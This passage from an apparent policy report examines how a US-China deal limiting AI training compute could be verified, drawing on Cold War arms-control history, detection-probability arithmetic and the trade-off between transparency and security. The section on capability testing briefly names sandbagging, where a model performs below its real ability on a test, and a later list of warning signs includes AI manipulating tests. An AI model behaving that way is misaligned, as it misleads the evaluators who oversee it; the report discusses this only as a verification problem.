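*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Meters built into chips, for example, might take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. The table below combines Ansari's ratings with MIRI's assessment and the tests described above.

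| Step | Usable now | Needs engineering | Needs research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | Visits, cameras, sales records | A registry that follows every new chip from the factory | A reliable way to find small hidden sites |
| Locate | Repeat visits | Timed signals on most chips | Keys that a state can't extract |
| Record | Cloud billing records, site power meters | Network taps, power sensors on thousands of chips | Tamper-proof meters inside chips |
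| Recompute | Small-scale repeats of inference | A facility that both sides trust | Repeats or cryptographic proofs of frontier training |
| Resolve doubts | Short-notice visits, interviews, shutdown | Rules for handling alarms | Detectors that stay accurate against new disguises |

"Usable now" means that the technology exists, not that either government has agreed to it.

Some groups are moving from single chips to racks of servers. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (Amodo, 2026) describes two projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot recomputation system that combines network taps with *DiFR* on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo's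 account gives no results for either project.

### Evaluators inside companies

For the example rule, the outside evaluators in Amodei's September plan could be more useful than any power sensor. Someone who can read a company's job schedule and talk to its engineers can find out directly which training runs are under way and how big they are.

But these evaluators check whether one company is doing what it said it would. A rival government wants to know whether anyone in the country is breaking the deal, including the army, a spy agency or a company that never let evaluators in. An evaluator at Anthropic learns nothing about a secret government data center. The rival would also have to believe the evaluator. In Cankaya's threat model, a government and all its companies may be working together to deceive the other side, so Beijing would have little reason to trust a report from an American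 evaluator.

Evaluators could still help a later treaty. They would learn which records are informative and what normal operations look like, and they would add to the people who might notice and report a secret project. They would become part of verification between states only if the rival, or an international body it trusted, could choose some of them.

### Why capabilities are harder to judge than compute

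A compute cap is only a proxy for limits on dangerous abilities, but chips are easier to measure consistently than abilities are. Two honest inspectors who count the chips in a room should get the same number. If they test the same model, they may get different results, because the results depend on the questions they ask, the tools they give the model and how much effort they put into drawing out its abilities. A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found how to bring it out.

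MIRI wrote in March that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. A developer could also cheat by submitting a weaker model than the one it uses. Secure areas inside chips could confirm that the tested weights match the deployed ones, but current versions may not withstand an attack by a state. Harack and colleagues also list sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability on a test, as an open problem. Matching the weights wouldn't solve that, because inspectors testing the deployed model would still underestimate its ability.

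A deal could use compute to decide which models need testing. The EU's AI Act does roughly this. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations has high-impact capabilities, and then requires the developer to assess the risks and report serious incidents. But developers report the compute figures themselves, and Ansari found no independent technical way to check them.

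## The case that partial verification plus intelligence is enough

Supporters of a restraint deal argue that it is worth signing if each side would probably detect, in time to respond, any violation big enough to matter. Each state would use its own spies and satellites alongside whatever inspection rights it could negotiate. No arms control treaty has offered stronger assurance. Total certainty is unobtainable, according to the preface to Allan Krass's 1985 book *Verification: How Much Is Enough?*, so governments have to decide what scale of cheating would be militarily significant.

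### "Adequate" verification in the 1970s

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements known together as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defenses against missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Neither agreement gave either side's inspectors access to the other country. Each side watched the other mainly with reconnaissance satellites, euphemistically known as "national technical means" (*Arms control and satellites*, The Space Review).

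The SALT negotiators based the limits on what satellites could see. Analysts could count missile silos and submarines from space, but not the warheads inside a missile. The Congressional Research Service (1982) gave this as part of the reason SALT I limited launchers rather than missiles or warheads. SALT II (1979) went further. Once a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as having several, so analysts only had to recognize the type. A compute cap is a similar compromise between what governments worry about and what inspectors can count.

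Both sides also promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means and not to deliberately hide things from them. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, searched 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found ten promises not to interfere and seven not to hide things, all in two-country treaties. In an AI deal, a promise like this would make it a violation to disguise a data center's cooling towers, whatever was going on inside. But the promises were vague about which methods they protected. Krass's book for SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, explains that states kept the right to block spying unrelated to the treaty. Such a promise would probably not protect hacking into a data center's control system.

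American officials called this level of checking adequate. In the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper for a mock Senate hearing, Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman defined verification as adequate if it made "the chances of timely discovery high enough to deter a significant violation". They conceded that the Soviet Union might be able to hide about 100 extra long-range missiles of an existing type. That was about 4% of the 2,250 missile launchers and bombers that SALT II allowed each side, too few to change the balance. New types of weapon were much harder to hide, because they took at least ten years to develop and deploy and needed 10 to 30 visible test flights.

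Milburn and Watman also thought the United States could act on much weaker evidence than a court would require. If it saw something suspicious, it could ask the Soviet Union for an explanation, and an evasive answer would itself be evidence.

### "Effective" verification in the 1980s

Critics thought this standard was too lax. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that the risk of discovery hadn't deterred Soviet cheating and that the violations were often militarily significant. Its main examples were a new missile (the SS-25) and a missile-tracking radar. The Reagan administration said it would insist on "effective" verification instead.

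Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, defined effective verification at Senate hearings on the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. He said it meant that the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. In 1992, Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations, even if they posed no immediate risk. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) quotes both statements.

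As written, the two standards are very similar. Both allow for small violations going unnoticed and require timely detection. Nitze's is stricter about the response, which has to cancel what the cheater gained.

The INF Treaty also gave each side the right to inspect the other's missile sites, but verification missed 72 SS-23 missiles, a type covered by the treaty, that the Soviet Union had given to three of its allies. The United States didn't know about these transfers until early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was getting rid of its SS-23s. The 72 missiles were equal to about 4% of the number that the Soviet Union destroyed under the treaty, which was 1,846. American negotiators had never asked about such transfers, partly because they didn't want to discuss similar missiles that West Germany owned. The US government still concluded in 1993 that the treaty had strengthened Western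 security.

A 4% error might matter more in AI. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an Epoch AI dataset that attributes 1.12 million frontier chips to China. If 4% of those were missing and as fast as the chips assumed earlier, they could complete a forbidden run of $10^{26}$ operations in a little over two months. So the Cold War record supports the principle of tolerating small violations, but doesn't show how small they have to be.

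### How weak checks add up

Suppose a state has four ways of finding a secret training run. Chip sales records would reveal 40% of such runs, satellites 30%, whistleblowers 30% and electricity data 20%. (These numbers are illustrative.) If the checks are independent, the cheater has to escape all four, so the chance of discovery is

$$d = 1 - (0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.8) \approx 76\%$$

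By the earlier formula for the would-be cheater, with a penalty of 5 for being caught, the best check alone deters only runs that would bring a gain of up to about 3.3, while all four checks together deter runs that would bring a gain of up to about 16.

The chance of discovery grows over time in the same way. A secret project has to escape discovery every month, so if its chance of discovery is 10% each month, its chance of discovery within a year is $1 - 0.9^{12}$, or about 72%.

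But checks often fail together. Baker and colleagues point out that an underwater data center would be hard to find through inspections and similar methods. Such a data center could also hide its cooling from satellites, and if it generated its own power, it wouldn't show up in electricity records either. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 MW and note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce power in this range. A small, loyal staff would likewise make both whistleblowers and spies less useful as checks.

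Suppose the cheater has a 30% chance of finding a hiding place that defeats every check. Each check still catches the same share of runs on average, so it must do better against the remaining 70%. The results are nevertheless worse:

| Chance of discovery | Independent checks | 30% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Four checks together | 76% | 63% |
| 10% a month, after one year | 72% | 59% |
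| 10% a month, after two years | 92% | 68% |

A shared blind spot of this size caps the chance of discovery at 70%, no matter how many similar checks the state adds or how long it waits. The table's figures are also based on a cheater choosing its hiding place by chance, whereas a cheater that knows about the blind spot will use it every time.

It therefore helps to combine checks that fail for different reasons. Satellites and electricity data both help locate the building, while sales records track the chips and can reveal a missing shipment even if the chips are under the sea. A second satellite adds less than an informant at a chip distributor, even if the satellite is more reliable on its own. More checks also produce more false alarms. Four independent checks that each have a 5% chance of wrongly indicating a violation will together produce at least one false alarm about 19% of the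 time.

### Setting the cap below the danger level

Governments can also make undetected cheating less useful by choosing a low cap. Suppose they think models become dangerous at about $10^{26}$ operations, and cap training runs at $10^{24}$. At the chip speeds assumed earlier, a state could break this cap with about 290 chips in 100 days. Nobody could rely on finding a site that small. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that 100 H100 chips fit into a 12-meter container with nothing distinctive on the outside, and that even 1,000 need only cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets. But a model trained at the 290-chip site would use only about a hundredth of the computation thought to be dangerous.

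To reach the danger level in 100 days, the state would need about 29,000 chips, well above the roughly 10,000 at which satellites reliably detect a site. It could stay below that size by running 8,000 chips for a year, but at a 10% monthly chance of discovery, its chance of being caught would rise from about 29% over 100 days to 72% over the year.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, uses a margin like this. It bans training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, a level developers exceeded for several models in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose that level because they expect models below it to be safe with current methods, and because nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ need approval and monitoring. Many existing models are above the cap, and anyone can download some of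 them, so the treaty sets a separate limit of $10^{23}$ for further training of existing models. Other proposals leave a smaller margin. Of the four draft deals with specific caps that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, two would allow runs of up to $10^{27}$ operations.

The margin shrinks as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed for a given ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a hundredfold margin would last about four years. But after only one year, a dangerous run would need about 9,600 chips for 100 days, which is already too small for satellites to find reliably. A single discovery can also remove much of the margin at once. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

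This is why MIRI's draft also bans research into better training methods, but that ban is harder to check than the cap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that secret AI research looks harder to detect than past secret weapons programs, because chips and data centers are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few of them. Scher and colleagues hope to keep track of the researchers instead. They estimate that top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for foreign officials to interview many of them. A handful of people working on an unusual approach with ordinary computers could still escape notice.

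### What Wagman and MIRI propose

Shlomit Wagman used to head Israel's authority against money laundering, a crime that governments try to deter without expecting to catch every case. In her September article, she called perfect verification impossible. She wanted cheating to be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that complying makes strategic sense, which puts the would-be cheater's formula into words.

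Her pact would slow or stop particular kinds of development when agreed warning signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up. It wouldn't limit the overall pace of development. Her examples of warning signs include AI doing much more AI research by itself, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sharp gains in biological or hacking skills, and unusual jumps in compute.

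Under this plan, neither side has to give up much until a warning sign appears, so being cheated early on would do little harm. But a foreign government could probably see only the last of these signs for itself, because the others appear inside laboratories. Wagman thinks Amodei's outside evaluators could help inside companies, but not between rival states.

MIRI's draft would require each country to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into declared, monitored sites within 120 days. Sixteen such chips would need about two years to reach the cap of $10^{24}$ operations. Scher and colleagues admit that finding clusters this small would be hard.

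The proposed treaty would supplement chip tracking with national intelligence and whistleblowers, which are meant to cover the chips that a government leaves off its declaration. The United States and China would each keep using their own intelligence services to judge compliance, and the treaty's technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad, and confidentiality contracts couldn't stop them from reporting violations.

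A country could also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the treaty council's decision, and in the meantime foreign officials could watch it and search anyone leaving. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year.

This arrangement has a serious flaw. The council can order an inspection only by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own sites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that states have tended not to request challenge inspections when a great power protects the violator. They propose letting anomalies in compute data trigger inspections automatically. MIRI's version would still have some value. A veto wouldn't reveal what was in the building, but it would make the other side more suspicious, much as an evasive Soviet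 answer would have done in 1979.

### Could one secret run be enough?

The argument for partial verification assumes that a single undetected violation does limited damage. That was true of missiles, because hiding one added only one to a state's arsenal, but it may not be true of AI. A state that secretly trained a much better model could copy it within hours and run it on all its available chips. If the model could disable the rival's defenses or greatly speed up the next round of research, the first violation might already be militarily significant. Even if the rival then restarted its own training, it could be too late, and verification would fail Nitze's test.

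American officials worried about something similar in the 1970s. In a secret 1977 report for the US arms control agency, RAND asked whether satellites could give enough warning of a hidden Soviet effort to gain a major advantage. It suggested that Soviet leaders might think the advantage large enough to try for.

At the time, the best reassurance was that weapons programs were slow. Milburn and Watman divided the work after the research stage into development, testing, production and deployment. Even if the United States had only a 50% chance of noticing each stage, a program had about a 6% chance of getting through all four unnoticed. An AI project might skip some of these stages. If a state already had hidden chips in a working building, perhaps only two stages would remain, training the model and using it, and the chance of escaping notice would rise to 25%. Developers can also test a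 model indoors, whereas missile tests were visible from far away.

Supporters of partial verification reply that one secret run probably wouldn't produce a large advance, because developers usually need many experiments and several generations of models. Suppose a decisive model took three secret runs of 100 days, one after another. At a 10% monthly chance of discovery, the chance of being caught would rise from 29% for one run to about 65% for all three. This reply is weaker if a secret project can start from a model already close to the danger level.

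Running a model also takes chips. A state that has hidden only a few thousand can't run millions of copies, and if it moves the model to declared data centers, it has to fool the inspectors there. But Scher and colleagues accept part of the objection. They want to stop development before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards a deal would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would require more intrusive checks.

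Finally, a cheater can't be sure that its model would be decisive. Milburn and Watman expected Soviet generals to distrust weapons they hadn't tested thoroughly. A state can test a hacking model on copies of its rival's systems, but it can't be certain the copies are accurate, and testing the model on the real systems might expose the project. The rival may also have nuclear weapons the model can't disable. These doubts should make a cautious government hesitate, but they offer less protection against an overconfident or desperate one.

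A state could also break the deal openly. Scher and colleagues considered the objection that a country with thousands of working chips could race for superintelligence before anyone stopped it. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay superintelligence by a decade or more, but would also end the safe uses of AI. They chose to keep the chips because they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the deal would be enough. Past treaties give less reason for optimism about enforcement. Ifft, writing for the Deep Cuts Commission (a group of American, Russian and German arms control experts), judged that responding effectively to violations was probably the weakest part of verification regimes, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

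### When each side is right

The disagreement is mostly about how valuable a secret lead would be and how long it would take to get one. The table below uses a penalty of 5, as before. The third column gives how long a secret project would have to last for a 10% monthly chance of discovery to deter it. The fourth gives the monthly chance of discovery needed to deter a single 100-day run.

| Gain from cheating | Chance of discovery needed | Time needed at 10% a month | Monthly chance needed for a 100-day run |
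|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 3 months | 10% |
| 10 | 67% | 10 months | 28% |
| 100 | 95% | 29 months | 60% |

So partial verification is enough if a secret lead would be useful but not decisive, and if getting it would take about a year. Allowing the other side two months to respond would raise the 10 months in the table to 12. A cheater that had to buy chips, build a site and then train several models would probably need at least that long.

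The critics are right if a state could gain a decisive lead from one run on chips it had already hidden. Monitoring would then need a 60% chance each month of finding the project, and there is no published evidence that any government can do that. If the shared blind spot gives the cheater a 30% chance of evading every check, deterring a gain of 10 takes about 20 months instead of 10. Deterring a gain of 100 becomes impossible, because it requires a 95% chance of discovery and the chance can never exceed 70%.

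As training methods improve, partial verification that was enough when the parties signed a deal might become too weak a year or two later, unless they can lower the cap and tighten the checks at least as fast as the technology advances. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the inspection rules of the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention still largely work because chemical weapons have hardly changed since then, while AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months.

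## Why being watched is costly and how that narrows the room for a deal

Monitoring can make a restraint deal safer, but an inspector who can tell whether a data center is carrying out a forbidden training run can also learn what else the site does, how well it works and perhaps how to disable it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency-security trade-off and argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that it is the main reason rivals so seldom limit their weapons.

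### A floor and a ceiling

In their model, one state can arm in secret while another watches it. (An appendix by Coe and Vaynman lets both states arm, and the main results still hold.) In each period the first state can pay for a secret effort that may or may not produce a new weapon. The watcher offers concessions in return for compliance. If it finds cheating, it can withdraw them, start an arms race or attack. The watched state has no reason to cheat in secret as long as

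$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ge \delta\lambda\,(W-P)-k$$

Here $\tau$ is the chance that the watcher notices one period's effort, $\lambda$ is the chance that the effort succeeds, and $k$ is its cost. $S$ is the two states' combined savings from avoiding a conflict, which is the most the watcher can offer as a reward. $W$ is what the watched state could get once it had the weapon, $P$ is what it gets if the deal collapses, and $\delta$ discounts the future. The left side is the reward a cheater expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain by trying.

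Solving for $\tau$ gives the minimum monitoring that deters cheating. This minimum rises quickly if the technology lets a cheater succeed sooner. With illustrative values of $\delta = 0.95$, $S = 4$, $W-P = 12$ and $k = 0.2$, it is 16% per period if an effort has a 10% chance of success and 43% if it has a 20% chance.

A deal requires the watcher to see some minimum amount, the floor. If satellites and spies alone can provide that much, the states can make a deal without inspectors. Otherwise the watched state has to open up, which improves the watcher's prospects in a war or an arms race. Beyond some point, the ceiling, the watcher would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. It can't credibly promise not to, so the watched state refuses to open up that far. A deal that needs inspectors is therefore possible only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling.

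Under the earlier formula, a penalty of 5 deters a would-be cheater from a gain of 10 only if the chance of detection is at least 67%. Suppose the watcher's own intelligence provides 30%, and each percentage point added by inspections also reveals secrets worth 0.2 to the watcher. If the deal is worth 10 to the watcher, it keeps the deal until the secrets are worth more than that, so the highest possible chance of detection is $30 + 10/0.2 = 80\%$. If each point revealed secrets worth 0.4, the maximum would be 55%, which is too low to deter cheating.

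| Gain from cheating | Floor | Mild trade-off (ceiling 80%) | Severe trade-off (ceiling 55%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | Deal without inspectors | Deal without inspectors |
| 10 | 67% | Deal with inspectors | No deal |
| 100 | 95% | No deal | No deal |

Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed nothing useful except whether the other side was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, a cheater gets no head start, because the other side sees the effort at once and responds as quickly as it would have without a deal.

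This answer is surprising if you think a decisive lead makes any deal hopeless, but it suits some AI deals better than others. It works for a rule that only requires states to declare large training runs. Under a deal that halts training, however, a state would have to restart before it could respond to cheating, so it could end up worse off than if it had never signed. The model also assumes that a successful cheater immediately reveals its new weapon to gain bargaining power. A state that secretly trained an AI model might instead keep it secret and use it for the next round of research.

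### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Iraq suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs by 1996, yet the United States invaded in 2003 largely to end them. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, explain why Iraq didn't give inspectors full access. The inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programs and also protected Saddam personally. At the time, the US was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

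On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites where an inspection might have done so. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Anyone could see a battleship under construction, and building one took years, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Armies and air forces were harder to watch because conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could quickly be put to military use. Inspectors in Germany after the First World War had shown that such limits could be checked. But Britain refused to accept inspectors because they would have found how far its stocks had run down, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the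 cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

The INF Treaty negotiations show that the amount of inspection a state will accept can change. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have had access to sensitive American factories. In the second round, the US proposed intrusive inspections of only one production facility. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Another INF instrument told missile types apart by the neutrons they gave off, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

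The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This makes the cases important, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused, because other obstacles were present too. Officials can also use the risk of spying as an excuse to refuse inspections. In the 1980s, Soviet political leaders accepted inspectors once they concluded that their military was resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power.

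Politics can matter more than the trade-off, either by blocking a deal or by making one possible. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before the risk of spying becomes the obstacle. Vaynman's later book argues that domestic uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. So a deal may still be unlikely even with a low floor and a high ceiling.

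### Missiles, biotechnology and AI data centers

The floor and the ceiling depend partly on two properties of the technology, which Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe in *Dual Use Deception*. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. When it is low, the watcher has to look more closely, which raises the floor. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, a close look reveals more about other things, which lowers the ceiling.

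Vaynman and Volpe applied the idea to 24 technologies, splitting some by period to give 29 cases. Five fell into what they call the "dead zone", where military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones and the technology is highly integrated: biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970, drones, cyber weapons and motor vehicles. Only biotechnology produced an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

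In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and for its space program. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads. American analysts could now tell them apart, and the US stopped demanding inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success of SALT I to better satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe say the change in the rockets had an independent effect. The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different approaches to AI. A government could work on better sensors, or it could try to make permitted and forbidden work easier to tell apart.

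Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, places AI data centers between missiles and biotechnology.

| | Silo-based missiles since 1970 | Biotechnology since 1953 | AI data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling banned from permitted use | Easy, because silos look unlike space launch sites | Hard, because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons agents | Easy to see a large site, hard to tell which job it is running |
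| Integration with other activities | Low: a few costly missions | High: many civilian industries | High: products, research, intelligence and military work can share one site |

Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic, expecting AI to fall in the dead zone and efforts to control its military uses to face "insurmountable challenges". But they reason mainly about finished military systems, whose purpose may be visible only in the code. A cap on training compute is easier to monitor because chips need factories, power and cooling. Their study also excluded technologies that are only components of weapons, such as microprocessors, so the forecast extends their theory to something outside its 29 cases. The forecast still seems right for any rule that depends on reading an AI system's code.

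Nuclear energy is a more encouraging comparison. Civilian and military programs use much the same equipment, but the technology has few other uses, so inspectors learn little about a country's wider military strength. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. They also saw that inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack by letting it confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

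A state could make AI more like nuclear energy in this respect by moving its largest training runs to sites that do nothing else. Its military and intelligence work would then go elsewhere, and the rival would want to know about those places too. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar split in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which gave inspectors extensive access to reactors and centrifuge plants but not to military bases. That could work because a bomb needs fissile material, and inspectors were watching the plants that made it. But a military data center exempt from inspection could carry out an entire forbidden training run by itself, unless the parties also limited its number of chips.

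### How the problems feed one another

Daley considers a US-Chinese declaration rule much like the earlier example. To check compliance, a monitor might look at chip inventories, how the chips are connected, how busy they are, network traffic and the training job. From this, the monitor could learn how quickly the country can bring computing power into use, where the bottlenecks are, and how a leading laboratory organizes its most valuable work.

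Releasing less data helps only partly, because AI is also getting better at analyzing what is released. A rival could infer how often a laboratory runs experiments from a series of bare compliance reports, and how reliable a country's chips are from a pattern of outages. The rival can also store the reports and reanalyze them with better systems years later, so the watched state has to guess at future methods of analysis as well as present ones.

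Daley argues that these problems form a loop. Fear of spying leads the watched state to hold back data, which makes the other side less sure that the watched state is complying. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which makes the fear of spying worse. Better analysis speeds up the loop because it helps find violations and also makes any given data more revealing.

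"A technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement," Daley writes. Whether it does depends on which effect is larger. In the illustration above, the floor for a gain of 10 was 67% and the ceiling was 80%. Suppose better analysis raises what the watcher can detect on its own from 30% to 40%, but doubles the value of the secrets exposed by each further percentage point to 0.4. The ceiling falls to $40 + 10/0.4 = 65\%$, which is below the floor, so no deal is possible. If the watcher could detect 45% on its own, the ceiling would be 70% and a deal would still be just possible. At 67%, the watcher wouldn't need inspectors, which is the effect Coe and Vaynman expected from better sensors.

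Politics can eliminate the room for a deal without any change in technology. If skeptical legislators insisted on an 85% chance of detection, the floor would be above the original ceiling of 80%. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. In that history, experts could estimate what a network of seismographs would miss, but politicians decided how much of that risk to accept. The level of acceptable risk was part of the 1963 dispute over inspection quotas for a nuclear test ban.

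The loop isn't inevitable. In the INF talks, the US lowered its verification demands because it feared spying, and both governments accepted that some violations might go unnoticed. Governments that think one secret training run could be decisive would find it much harder to accept weaker verification.

### Showing compliance and little else

Daley calls his main remedy filterability. The monitoring system should separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore the secrets they come across. The watched state should also be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. In the two-threshold illustration, a filter that cut the leak from 0.4 to 0.2 per point would raise the ceiling from 55% to 80%.

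Choosing a different kind of monitoring can also help, because intrusiveness has several dimensions. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a nuclear disarmament research center at Uppsala University, scores 31 arms control agreements on six features, including the depth of access, the independence of the inspectors and whether inspections start automatically. Independent inspectors or automatic triggers for inspections could strengthen a regime without giving anyone more access to the chips.

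Managed access, the low-tech version of a filter, is a set of inspection rules that let the host shield secrets while the inspector checks the agreed point. At a data center, the host might cover the network equipment and blank the screens while inspectors count servers. The Chemical Weapons Convention has such rules for challenge inspections, but according to Baker and colleagues, no state had requested one as of 2021. The rules therefore haven't been tested in the hardest case, a visit to a suspected site in a hostile country.

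Inspectors can count objects fairly easily without learning secrets, but confirming that an object is what the host says it is can be much harder. American and Soviet treaties mostly focused on missiles and bombers rather than the warheads themselves, and *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) attributes this partly to the difficulty of checking a warhead without revealing its design. After decades of work, physicists are still proposing new ways to do such checks.

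For AI, the most ambitious filter is the kind of cryptographic proof described earlier, known as a zero-knowledge proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) groups existing systems by what they can prove:

- that a particular model produced a given output
- that each step of a training run used the data and weights the developer had committed to
- that a run had some overall property, such as adding a declared amount of noise to protect privacy

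A developer can combine proofs of single training steps into one certificate for a whole run, so a verifier could check the run without seeing the data. *Private Proofs of When and Where* (2026) applies the same idea to location. An owner might prove, for example, that a chip is operating inside an American data center without saying which one.

Like recomputation, a proof covers only the work the operator declares, so inspectors would still have to count the chips and account for idle time. Ansari cites an assessment that the secure areas of existing chips can't yet support detailed checks of a workload unless someone looks at the customer's code or data, although the technology is getting closer.

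The question an inspector asks can also reveal a secret. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) warns that if the public statement fits only one possible system, anyone who can check the proof could in principle reconstruct that system, however good the cryptography. A proof that a run stayed below $10^{26}$ operations reveals much less than a proof of its exact size. But if inspectors could choose a new limit each time, ten yes-or-no answers would narrow the size of a run to about a thousandth of the original range. A treaty would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors could ask them.

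Daley reports that recent work on minimal disclosure has measured and reduced such leaks in six bounded verification tasks. This is useful evidence that engineers can test for leakage instead of relying on an inspector's discretion. But a bounded task leaves out much of what a hostile state could do, such as combining answers from many sites over several years. Daley doesn't think the results establish filterability for a whole treaty, and he calls it a conjecture that monitoring of frontier compute can achieve it against a state.

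Governments could also let software read the secrets and report only a verdict. MIRI describes a version of this for research limits, in which automated systems review AI code and call in a person only when necessary. The software would have access to many secrets, so both governments would have to be confident that it missed nothing important and sent nothing beyond the verdict.

### Trust in the hardware and inference from other sources

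American officials may suspect that a filter running on a Chinese-built device gives false readings, and Chinese officials may suspect that an American-built device contains a hidden transmitter. The sealed room described earlier is meant to avoid this problem by having each side supply its own computers, which check one another. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* expects zero-knowledge proofs to replace this repeated checking "if and when they become viable". Both sides would still need to trust the equipment that recorded what the chips did, because a proof based on false records would be worthless.

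An international inspectorate could also act as the filter by examining everything and telling the other side only whether the state had complied. Coe and Vaynman think this could remove the trade-off in principle. In practice, a state may fear that the inspectorate is biased or that a rival has spies inside it, as Iraq had reason to fear. MIRI's draft treaty would have the inspectorate share its findings in full, which makes it harder for the inspectorate to cover up a violation but means it no longer limits what the other side learns.

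No protocol can control what intelligence agencies work out from other sources. Suppose the monitoring system reveals only that a laboratory declared a large run in March and finished it in June. Satellite images show the site's cooling equipment, job advertisements show which specialists the laboratory is hiring, and the finished model goes on sale in September. A rival could combine these facts to infer how many chips the laboratory used, how efficiently they ran and how long it spends on testing. Daley accepts that some such leakage is unavoidable.

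How much a country risks by opening up further depends on what its rival already knows. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to face a milder trade-off because inspectors learn less there that is new. During the Cold War, the US favored inspections while the more secretive Soviet Union resisted them, and China may see the same imbalance in AI. But existing knowledge can also make a new piece of data more damaging. A list of data centers is more useful to a saboteur who already has the plans of their cooling systems, and American companies publish a lot about these systems.

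## Inspection disputes from the Baruch Plan to the 1963 test ban

The United States and the Soviet Union argued about nuclear inspections for 17 years before they signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests. If verifiability decides what rivals can agree on, their success in reaching deals should have depended on how easily violations could be detected. The 1963 treaty fits that pattern closely, but the earlier failures fit it less well because the two governments also fought over who should give something up first, and sometimes neither much wanted a deal.

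### Why the first planners didn't trust inspection alone

In January 1946 the US State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official, how the world might control atomic energy. A board of consultants carried out most of the study. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the board, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was its leading scientist. The consultants began with the obvious scheme, in which countries promise not to build bombs and inspectors check that they comply. They unanimously concluded that this scheme offered no prospect of security.

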